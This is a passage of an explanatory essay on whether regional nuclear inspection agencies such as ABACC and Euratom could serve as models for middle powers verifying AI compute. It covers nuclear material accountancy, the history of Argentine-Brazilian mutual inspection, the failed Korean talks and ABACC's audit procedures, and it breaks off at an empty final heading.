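# Regional nuclear inspection agencies (ABACC and Euratom) as models for verifying AI compute

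## Safeguards, compute and the argument for a regional agency

Neighbouring states use a regional nuclear inspection agency to check that nuclear material on their territory stays in peaceful use. There are two such agencies in the world. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), founded in 1991, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. It is based in Rio de Janeiro and applies a common set of rules, which the non-profit NTI lists as the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC). *ABACC to the future*, in Physics Today, reports that the system covers 77 nuclear facilities. Under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the European Commission can inspect civil nuclear material across the European Union and has legal authority over the companies that hold it. Euratom's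 newest reporting rules took effect on 6 July 2025, replacing a 2005 regulation (European Commission, 2025).

ABACC practises mutual inspection, in which nationals of each party check the other party's sites. Euratom practises supranational inspection, in which a common authority has legal power over operators inside its member states. Both work beside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global inspectorate. Researchers who want states to make checkable commitments about artificial intelligence have borrowed heavily from nuclear inspection, usually with the IAEA as their model. A regional agency might serve a narrower purpose, allowing a bloc of middle powers (states with substantial economic or technical strength that cannot match the United States or China in AI) to check its own members' computing power without relying on the great powers' intelligence services.

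### Verification and who carries it out

Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it promised. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, it can detect breaches, deter them, and let a party show that it is keeping its word. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that without verification, states have more reason to cheat, either because they expect to get away with it or because they expect others to cheat and want to do so first. Whether governments can reach an AI agreement at all may therefore depend on whether they can verify it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

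Arms control has mostly left inspection to the parties. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorted 99 verification mechanisms from treaties of 1959 to 2015 and found that in 58 of the 61 bilateral ones the parties inspected each other. In treaties with more members the share fell to 53 per cent, and the remainder used a standing body, either new or existing. Using the same database, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives two reasons for relying on a standing body: hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. ABACC is unusual in being a standing agency that serves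 only two states.

### The IAEA and material accountancy

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Most of that work follows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. These are the records, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether nuclear material is going where the state says it is. In exchange, the nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites this bargain as a possible model for access to AI.

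The model safeguards agreement of 1972, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, although full safeguards start only after mining and ore processing. It makes material accountancy, a four-step process, the measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as complements.

1. Declare. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where, and hands over the design of each facility so that inspectors can plan their checks.
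2. Record. Operators divide their sites into material balance areas, zones with a known boundary, and log everything that enters, leaves, is produced or is lost in each one.
3. Measure. At intervals the operator takes stock and lists every item by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors then check the list with their own counting, weighing, radiation detectors and laboratory samples.
4. Reconcile. The IAEA compares the stock that the books predict with the stock that the measurements find.

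The gap between the two has a name, material unaccounted for, and a simple formula:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If the measured stock is 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error alone could explain the gap. Under the model agreement, the IAEA is therefore expected to state the limits of accuracy along with the figure. A gap is easy to judge in a store of sealed, numbered fuel assemblies, because inspectors count whole items and the gap should be zero. It is much harder to judge in a plant that handles powders and liquids. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, it could not rule out a loss of 80 kg from its books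 alone.

Even a false declaration can help inspectors. Baker points out that a reporting duty forces a cheating state to tell a long, detailed lie, which is easier to catch than a short one. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

Under the model agreement, the IAEA must also make "full use" of the state's own accounting system and avoid duplicating it, but its verification must include independent measurements and observations. These two duties are in tension, and a regional agency between the state and the IAEA complicates them further.

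### How much, and how soon

No inspectorate can track every gram, so the model agreement sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA has set numerical values for both "timely detection" and "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The 80 kg of plutonium in the example above would be ten significant quantities.

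Timely detection means finding a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The time goals depend on how much work the material still needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | as above | three months |
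| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

Inspectors use these numbers to decide how often to visit and how large a sample to take, and outsiders can use them to judge whether the system is meeting its own standard.

Accountancy cannot find material that nobody declared. Safeguards specialists distinguish the correctness of a declaration (whether its contents are accurate) from its completeness (whether it contains everything it should). Reviewing the record, Baker finds that the older IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. States responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

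### Compute as the thing to verify

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny. Some of the policy he had in mind is no longer in force, including the American executive order that used this figure, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

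An inspector could relate this unit to a number of chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of the GPT-4 period, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips working for 100 days. An inspector who counts the chips at a site can therefore calculate the most training it could have done in a given period, but cannot tell from the count what the chips were doing.

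The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for checking chips rather than models because current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not good enough to prove anything about it to another party. Data and algorithms are also easy to copy and hide. Compute is necessary for frontier AI, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large clusters occupy buildings and draw a great deal of power. It is also quantifiable, and it is excludable because governments can withhold chips, unlike ideas. Its supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks AI is an easier case than nuclear technology in this respect, because the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain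 have one to three.

The UN brief acknowledges the obstacles. For example, a developer can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction, and experts disagree about whether verification built into the chips would work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate is that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, applies the accounting idea to AI most directly. One of the 24 IAEA tools she examines is the physical inventory listing, the itemised list from the measuring step above. She proposes a similar but confidential hardware inventory for data centres, covering chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to compel reports, and no such body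 exists. A regional agency is one candidate for that role.

### Nuclear lessons in the AI literature

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest review of how work on AI governance borrows from the nuclear domain, covering 43 works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular AI applications.

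They fall into four problem areas. The first is how societies initially handle a transformative technology, with lessons drawn from the 1930s and 1940s. The most common case is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a device for preserving American dominance. The second is strategy between rival powers, including deterrence and control over chip supplies. The third is international institutions and agreements, which includes the "IAEA for AI" and most of the work on verification. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where the work borrows from nuclear licensing, liability law and incident reporting.

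Hatz mostly cautions against copying institutions whole. The works she reviews point to the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the dominance of private companies and the lack of any agreement on the danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Chips also differ from uranium. They emit no radiation that would reveal them, and a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, have no nuclear counterpart, since anyone who obtains them can copy them without limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses the same difference. The method is also limited, because nuclear history happened only once and nobody can test how it would have gone under a different treaty. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it supplies concepts, shows what will not work and widens the range of proposals that people take seriously.

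Some authors object more strongly. Belfield accepts that a finished model is intangible but replies that the training run is tangible, and that inspectors can monitor it much as they monitor uranium enrichment. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, think the technical differences matter less than the institutional lesson. They credit the IAEA's success to a secretariat with political autonomy and in-house technical skill. As an example, they cite 2003, when the IAEA's head contradicted the American position by telling the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

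ABACC and Euratom are almost absent from this debate. Hatz does not mention either agency in the review, nor do Backovsky and Bryson, nor do Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose subject is the choice of inspector. Baker lists the 1991 agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA among his references, but he sets out to compare the global non-proliferation regime, the treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the nuclear test bans. If anyone has proposed an ABACC or a Euratom for AI by name, the proposal has not entered the main debate. In another policy area, the Brazilian think tank CEBRI treats ABACC as a precedent for cooperation on critical minerals, but warns that the conditions behind it do not transfer easily.

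Great powers also lead in several of the best-developed AI proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build their draft agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China, and Belfield's plan for a joint AI project has the United States leading its allies. Middle powers would mostly join arrangements that others had designed.

### The argument in five premises

There seems to be no standard published version of the argument for a regional agency. The version here draws on the nuclear precedents and the work on compute, and concludes that a bloc of middle powers could jointly verify commitments on AI compute without depending on great-power intelligence. It assumes that the members want such commitments. As an article in War on the Rocks puts it, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Given that interest, the argument needs five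 premises.

1. Peers can inspect each other, and outsiders will believe the result. Neighbours may be tempted to go easy on one another, or to cover for one another, so their findings have to convince states that took no part.
2. A regional body can work beside a global one, or without one. ABACC and Euratom both have the IAEA next to them. AI has no such agency, and a regional one might have to start alone.
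3. States can declare, count and check compute. This calls for an AI version of accountancy, with chips in place of nuclear material, some threshold in place of the significant quantity, and a detection goal shorter than the months that a frontier training run takes.
4. An agency can find undeclared activity without great-power intelligence. Baker reports that IAEA inspectors looking for secret sites receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which gather evidence with satellites, intercepts and agents of their own. A regional agency that needed the same tips would be back in the dependence it was meant to escape.
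5. Middle powers hold enough compute, or enough leverage over it, for their commitments to matter. A perfectly verified promise from states with few chips and no hold over the supply would do little to limit frontier AI.

If any of these premises is false, the full conclusion fails, though a narrower one might hold. For example, if the fourth is false, a bloc could still confirm what its members declare and leave the search for hidden data centres to states with satellites.

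## Why Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil are the main evidence that peers can inspect each other, though in the 1970s they looked like poor candidates. Both were military dictatorships with a long rivalry, and their armed forces had contingency plans for war with each other. Both were also learning to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235), a process that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The richest source on what changed is *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), the transcript of a 2012 meeting at which retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries answered historians' questions with declassified papers in front of them. The editors warn that such witnesses tend to remember the cooperation as smoother than the documents show, partly because both governments use its success to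 resist outside demands.

### From rivalry to common rules

Until the 1990s neither Argentina nor Brazil would join the NPT or fully accept the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. According to *Un arduo camino a la cooperación* (Zaccato, 2025), they saw both treaties as obstacles to their own development and as a way of freezing unequal access to nuclear technology. This shared grievance made them allies in international meetings, but a dispute over water hindered cooperation between them. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, a few kilometres upstream of Argentina, which feared it would affect the flow to a dam of its own. Between 1967 and 1979 the two governments tried and failed four times to draft a nuclear agreement. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), an archival study, records that in 1974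 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a memorandum recommending cooperation that it would have to wait for the "resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu.

Outsiders proposed inspection in the 1970s. In 1974, West German negotiators, who hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors, suggested a South American inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom. In 1977, an American congressman, Paul Findley, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's sites. Brazil dismissed both ideas. Argentina liked Findley's, which might have eased its relations with Canada, an important nuclear partner. Mutual inspection had therefore been proposed 14 years before the treaty, and the main thing missing was Brazil's consent.

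Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dam dispute in October 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935, and the two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Neither country promised in it to forgo nuclear weapons, and both continued to develop uranium enrichment in secret, outside any safeguards. Argentina's president told Brazil's before announcing in November 1983 that enrichment had succeeded at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's president gave Argentina's the same advance notice before announcing in 1987 that Brazil had succeeded too, with a plant at Iperó, near São Paulo.

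By then both countries had civilian presidents. In May 1985 Raúl Alfonsín's government in Argentina suggested that the two countries negotiate mutual safeguards and renounce "peaceful" nuclear explosions, according to the Wilson Center, which holds the document. Brazil declined the safeguards but agreed to a joint working group, which Alfonsín and Brazilian President José Sarney announced at Foz do Iguaçu that November. The two presidents issued four more declarations by the end of 1988. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney and a party of about a hundred around Pilcaniyeu, and in April 1988 Sarney received him at Iperó. Technicians also toured each other's plants. Roberto Ornstein, then head of international affairs at Argentina's nuclear commission, recalled that hosts let visitors grasp a plant's size and capacity but withheld commercially valuable manufacturing details.

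Formal inspection came quickly after that. In July 1990 the governments asked their specialists to draft a common system, so that anyone handling nuclear material would face the same rules in either country. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who later became ABACC's secretary, said in a talk published in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC* that the group met five or six times that year and nobody mentioned a new agency. Its members assumed that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other country.

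On 28 November 1990 the new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, signed the *Argentine-Brazilian Declaration of Common Nuclear Policy* (1990), as the IAEA titled it when circulating the text. According to an English text kept by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the declaration approved the specialists' rules, the SCCC, and gave the two governments 45 days to exchange lists of their facilities and initial inventories. They exchanged them in January 1991 and began trial inspections before they had a treaty. They signed the treaty creating ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991, and it took effect that December.

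The presidents' wish for an agency surprised the specialists, but there was a practical reason for it. If one country's nuclear commission found an anomaly at the other's plant, the finding could immediately become a dispute between the two governments. A separate agency could deal with it first. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared the agency to cotton placed between two crystals. It was also meant to act as a buffer in both countries' dealings with the IAEA.

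### Rival explanations

Many scholars credit the return to civilian rule for the change in policy. John Redick, writing for the Stimson Center in 1995, attributed the change to domestic politics and to a broad improvement in relations that began in the late 1970s. Alfonsín, who became president after Argentina's defeat in the 1982 Falklands/Malvinas War, had reason to want a quiet border. He was trying to assert control over an unruly army and did not want to spend scarce money on military competition.

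Mallea and colleagues conclude that civilian rule deepened cooperation but did not start it. The generals had already settled the water dispute, as the LSE points out, and signed the 1980 agreement. How secure each civilian president was also seems to have mattered. Sarney had become president only because the man Congress had chosen died before taking office. He needed the military's support, and he put off formal inspections. Collor, the first Brazilian president in over two decades to win a direct election, accepted them within his first year.

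A second explanation is pressure from abroad. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States and other suppliers tightened their export controls, and a 1978 American law barred nuclear transfers to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their material. The United States also suspended the supply of enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru, and persuaded West Germany to withhold sensitive technology from Brazil. At first, both countries responded by stepping up their secret enrichment work.

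The pressure also gave them a common opponent and a reason to reassure the world on their own terms. Argentina's 1985 proposal aimed to offer "sufficient guarantees" of peaceful intent while avoiding the NPT. Both governments wanted mutual inspection largely as a substitute for the treaty, which they disliked more. Ornstein attributed the haste of the Menem years to ministers who wanted better relations with Washington. If they hoped for advanced technology in return, they were disappointed. Argentina soon had new cooperation agreements with the United States, France and Canada, but Ornstein recalled that none covered sensitive technology. The Brazilian diplomat Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves said Brazil's access did not improve either.

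Sara Kutchesfahani argued in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012 that scientists helped bring about the agreement. A working group made up mostly of scientists and officials was formed in 1985 and became a permanent committee in 1988. Its members met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, exchanged technical information and designed the inspection system that the presidents adopted. Some ties predated the group. The heads of the two nuclear commissions knew each other in the 1970s from the IAEA's governing board, and Marzo recalled that the negotiators of 1990 had met on a training course. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director interviewed for Physics Today, also believes that confidence grew first among engineers and then spread to political leaders.

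Yet the specialists did not make the main decisions, and some resisted. Rex Nazareth, who headed Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against opening Brazil's enrichment plant to Alfonsín because he expected demands for more transparency to follow. The community of experts helps explain why workable rules were ready in 1990, but it is a weaker explanation for why the two presidents wanted them.

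Economic integration is also only a partial explanation. The 1985 nuclear declaration accompanied a wider plan for integration, and the common market Mercosur dates from 1991, the same year as ABACC. Menem and Collor had both won office by promising to control inflation, and finance ministries in both countries regarded the nuclear programmes as a drain on the budget and a source of suspicion that might deter foreign investors. This helps to explain why cooperation advanced quickly in 1990, but not why it began, because trade between the two countries was modest at the outset.

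All four accounts assume a dangerous rivalry that somebody had to defuse. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes instead that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. For example, after the announcement about Pilcaniyeu, a Brazilian diplomat worked out that the plant lacked the electricity to enrich uranium on a significant scale. In August 1986, a newspaper revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, apparently for nuclear tests. Ornstein recalled "some bewilderment" in Argentina but no major concern.

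Memories differ on this point. At a 1996 workshop, nobody challenged the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists. Even so, the evidence that the nuclear rivalry was shallow is fairly strong. ABACC therefore shows that suspicious neighbours can inspect each other, but it doesn't establish that enemies can.

### Whether trust came before inspection

Argentina and Brazil had built a good deal of trust before regular inspections began, through 11 years of agreements, meetings and visits. The political scientist Jacques Hymans called the nuclear arrangements "more a symptom than a cause of the growing trust", and Mallea and colleagues broadly agree. This order of events matters to anyone who hopes to copy the agency, because states without much trust might expect inspectors to create it.

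That trust had limits. About a month before Alfonsín and Sarney first met in 1985, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Former military ministers in Brazil were saying publicly that the country would have a bomb by 1990. The presidential visits did little to settle such doubts technically, because nobody can check an inventory by walking through a plant. The negotiators' choice of a separate agency also suggests that they did not expect goodwill alone to survive an unexplained discrepancy.

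Most plausibly, Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection because they already trusted each other to a limited extent, and inspection then made that trust less dependent on who was in office. Outsiders could rely on the inspections too. Physics Today credits ABACC with creating the confidence both countries needed to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force for themselves in 1994 and to join the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

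### The Korean attempt

The two Koreas tried the opposite order. On 31 December 1991, after less than a week of talks devoted to the nuclear issue, they agreed on a joint declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). Article 4 of the *Joint Declaration of the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula*, as reproduced by the Peace Agreements Database, provided for inspection of sites "selected by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides", which gave each government a veto. The two governments left the procedures to a Joint Nuclear Control Commission, set up in March 1992.

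*Regional Non-Nuclear Options from South Korea's Perspective* (Cheon 2015, text from about 1994) gives the fullest account of what each side then demanded. South Korea wanted each side to be allowed 56 visits a year, 20 of them to military bases. Up to 12 a year would be special inspections, which the inspecting side could make anywhere it chose with 24 hours' notice and the other side could not refuse. North Korea replied that this broke Article 4. It offered to open its nuclear complex at Yongbyon if it could inspect every American military base in the South at the same time.

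Each government wanted to inspect what it feared most. South Korea suspected that North Korea was extracting plutonium at Yongbyon. The North wanted proof that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the South, as the South's president had declared. The South insisted on exchanging access to nuclear sites for access to nuclear sites, and bases for bases. It argued that its own nuclear sites had been open to the IAEA since 1975, so the North could not expect access to bases in return for finally opening Yongbyon. A Reuter report in The Independent described one meeting that ended without progress the day an international inspection team arrived in the North. In March 1993, after refusing the special inspections that the IAEA requested, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The commission has been stalled since that year, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of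 South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*.

Cheon gives three reasons why the Korean talks failed: the two states had almost no trust in each other, the North resisted openness of any kind, and neither had much capacity to monitor the other from a distance. Verification therefore depended on site visits, the most intrusive method available. Washington and Moscow had accepted such visits only after years of hotlines, notifications and data exchanges. Cheon worked at a research institute in Seoul and saw the talks from the southern side, but he blamed both governments for making unrealistic demands. He recommended that the South drop its demand for inspections that could not be refused, that the North stop asking to inspect all the American bases, and that both concentrate on nuclear material and facilities.

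The comparison with South America supports several of the explanations above. Argentine and Brazilian specialists had met for five years before they had to agree on inspection rules, while the Koreans started with a declaration and tried to fill in the rules afterwards. The dam dispute between Argentina and Brazil was over by 1980, but the Koreas were still formally at war. Argentina and Brazil also saw mutual inspection as an alternative to the NPT, whereas North Korea had signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in January 1992, so inspectors from the South would have been an extra burden. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, one failure is not enough to determine which difference was decisive.

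### Why the model may not carry over to minerals

In its article on critical minerals such as lithium and niobium, CEBRI attributes ABACC's durability to insulation from foreign ministries, continuity among technical staff, symmetrical verification, and a shared vital interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. Argentina and Brazil compete for income from minerals, so a shared interest there would have to be built through visible economic returns.

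CEBRI then lists five obstacles. Brazil's industrial base is much larger than Argentina's. Business leaders in both countries prefer global partners to regional ones. Neither country has enough capital or technology of its own, and most of the more than $25 billion in investment approved under Argentina's incentive scheme by early 2026 came from Chinese and Western sources. Argentine policy is volatile and the two countries' political calendars do not match, which has helped delay the launch of a joint ocean-monitoring satellite until 2027. Finally, Argentina has reason to fear that Brazil would dominate any joint body. The article recommends starting with working groups on tracing and certifying minerals, and considering an agency only after joint projects have succeeded.

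The central argument is persuasive, because under mutual restraint each country benefits when the other holds back, whereas one country may win a mining contract that the other loses. The point about foreign ministries fits the history less well. Diplomats drafted the 1985 proposal and sat on the working group, and they still hold seats on ABACC's governing commission. The agency seems to have had continuity among both diplomats and technicians through several changes of president.

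### Conditions for mutual inspection

Two ABACC directors told Physics Today that founding the agency required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. The record supports a somewhat more specific list.

1. The parties have settled their most serious quarrel. Brazil's president refused nuclear cooperation while the Itaipu dispute lasted, and the first agreement followed within a year of its settlement. The Koreas had settled nothing comparable.
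2. Neither side believes that the other is close to a decisive lead. Brazilian officials judged that Pilcaniyeu could not enrich on a large scale. Sarney's adviser Rubens Ricupero said that Brazil's own success in 1987 made agreement easier because "we had tied the game".
3. Both prefer mutual inspection to the likely alternative. Argentina and Brazil wanted to relieve foreign pressure without joining the NPT, but North Korea had already admitted the IAEA and had little to gain from admitting the South as well.
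4. Both have similar things to show. The SCCC applied the same rules to the same kinds of facility in each country. The Korean talks broke down over exchanging a nuclear complex for military bases.
5. Specialists from both sides have worked together before they have to write the rules. The Argentine and Brazilian committee had met regularly since 1985, and its members could draft a common system in months.
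6. Leaders will open sensitive sites before a treaty obliges them to. Alfonsín did so at Pilcaniyeu in 1987 without requiring a return visit, and Sarney reciprocated nine months later against the advice of his own nuclear chief.

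## How ABACC inspects

ABACC's inspectors work part-time. They are Argentine and Brazilian engineers and safeguards specialists whom ABACC calls away from their regular jobs for a few days at a time to inspect sites in the other country. A small permanent staff plans the visits, prepares the paperwork and evaluates the results.

### Four levels of control

The operator of each facility measures its nuclear material and keeps the accounts. A national authority (the Nuclear Regulatory Authority in Argentina, the National Nuclear Safety Authority in Brazil) oversees the operator, carries out domestic inspections and sends the accounting reports to ABACC. ABACC verifies those reports in both countries, and the IAEA also applies its own safeguards, mostly on joint visits. In a 1996 talk published by the Institute for Science and International Security, Marco Marzo called this arrangement complicated,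 "because there are so many interfaces", but said that it worked. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues warn in *30 years of ABACC* against mistaking the agency for a binational safeguards authority, since each country kept its own authority.

A four-member Commission governs ABACC. Each government names two members, in practice a senior official from its nuclear authority and a representative of its foreign ministry. The Commission approves the detailed rules and the list of inspectors. The permanent staff tell it about anything the inspectors could not explain.

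Those staff form the Secretariat, which has twelve officers, six from each country, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). One Argentine and one Brazilian share each technical area: planning and evaluation, operations, accounting, and technical support. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary come from different countries and swap posts every year.

Argentina and Brazil split ABACC's budget of about $5 million a year, Physics Today reported in 2022. That is roughly $67,000 per site, but the full cost is probably higher. In 1996, ABACC paid for inspectors' travel and a daily allowance, while their own countries kept paying their salaries.

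### Borrowed inspectors

In 1996 ABACC's pool had about 35 inspectors each from Brazil and Argentina. By the end of 2024 it had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and ABACC gives a total of 98 for 2025. The two governments propose inspectors, the Commission approves them, and the Secretariat chooses a team for each inspection. In 2024 the Secretariat used only 55 of the 100 inspectors, who worked about 1,200 days in total, or about 22 days each.

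The Secretariat tries to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who designs or runs the kind of plant they will visit. Marzo explained that the safeguards specialist tends to focus on the books and measurements, while the plant expert is more likely to notice an undeclared design change. ABACC's directors told Physics Today that this gives their teams an advantage over IAEA inspectors, who may not know a facility's technology in detail.

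Inspectors also have a motive that an international civil servant lacks. If Brazil secretly diverted material for a weapon, Argentina would have the most to fear, and the Argentine who had signed off the inventory would have failed his own country. Marzo said that inspectors felt this responsibility and were proud of it. The weakness is that inspectors work part-time. Many know a lot about reactors or laboratory analysis but little about auditing accounts, so ABACC has had to design procedures that they can complete on the spot.

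### The rules

The SCCC consists of two documents. The annex to the 1991 treaty fixes the basic points, such as where in the fuel cycle safeguards begin and end, and the two states can change it only by amending the treaty. The General Procedures contain the detailed requirements for records, measurements, reports and inspections, and the Commission can update them. Each facility also has an application manual, which sets out the measures for that site and the duties of its operator, the national authority and ABACC.

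The 1990 version matched the older IAEA agreements that both countries then had. When the governments decided to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, specialists had to rewrite it and operators had to change their record-keeping.

ABACC bases how often it inspects a facility on the type of plant, the type and amount of material it holds, how quickly it produces more, and how long a state would need to convert the material for a weapon. It can then adjust the frequency or scope of inspections based on the quality of the operator's measurements, the use of seals and cameras, and how easily inspectors can reach the material.

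Marzo claimed in 1996 that these rules left less to discretion than the IAEA's, which he considered so broad that the IAEA could inspect as often as it liked. He was comparing his own agency with a rival, but his point has some merit, because a government that opens its plants to a neighbour has good reason to want to know in advance how often the neighbour will inspect them.

### One inspection, from briefing to report

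An inspection begins at headquarters in Rio. The operations staff tell the inspectors which parts of the site to inspect, whether the plant is running and which questions remain open from earlier visits. Together they decide what to measure and how many items to sample. The accounting staff give the inspectors forms pre-filled with the stock at the last inspection and every change the facility has reported since. The inspectors collect seals, sampling flasks and instruments, then travel to the site.

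They usually start with the books. Nicolás (1997), in *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures*, describes an audit in six steps. The inspectors first compare the operator's ledger with the supporting documents, and then confirm that the opening figure matches the one from the previous inspection. Next they compare each change in the ledger with the reports that ABACC received, and add any changes too recent for a report. They use the result to calculate what the ledger should now show:

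expected book stock = book stock at last inspection + net changes already reported + net changes not yet reported

Suppose the last team confirmed 500 kg of uranium. The facility has since reported receiving 120 kg and shipping 80 kg, and last week it received another 15 kg. The ledger should show 555 kg. If it shows 552 kg, the inspectors have to explain the 3 kg difference before they leave, or record that they could not. Finally, the operator or the national authority signs the summary form and keeps a copy. The signature commits them only to the opening and closing figures in their own ledger, and the inspectors do not sign or copy the ledger.

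Most differences have routine causes. The procedure has codes for five kinds of difference: an error in ABACC's own database, rounding, a report that is not yet due, a late report or correction, and a discrepancy that the team could not resolve. A second code shows whether the difference changes the stock. An evaluator in Rio can therefore tell from the codes whether a discrepancy matters, without calling an inspector who has returned to work at a reactor. ABACC and the IAEA now use joint software for the same task, and ABACC carried out 95 such audits in 2024.

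An audit can only show that the records are consistent with one another, so the inspectors also count, weigh and measure the material itself. Because they cannot test everything, they follow a sampling plan. In a store of 200 containers, for example, a cheat might have to empty 20 to obtain a significant quantity. If the inspectors choose 20 containers at random and their instruments reliably detect an empty one, they have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of the emptied containers. Testing 40 would raise the chance to about 99 per cent but take twice the effort.

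For a more exact result, the team takes small samples for laboratory analysis. ABACC has no laboratory of its own and uses those of Brazil and Argentina. In the 1990s it sent each country's samples to the other, so that neither analysed its own material. Marzo complained that moving samples across South America was difficult and expensive. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect stray uranium particles, which laboratories can analyse separately.

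The team then checks the cameras and seals used to monitor the material between visits. Before a metal seal leaves Rio, staff mark it with a unique pattern and photograph it. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it back to headquarters, where staff cut it open and compare the pattern with the photograph to make sure the seal wasn't replaced.

Evaluation has two stages. The inspectors write the first assessment themselves, judging whether the planned checks were adequate and recommending what should happen next. "We don't want robot inspectors," Marzo said. The permanent staff then review the report together with the site's wider accounts and notify the national authority of the conclusions.

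### When something does not add up

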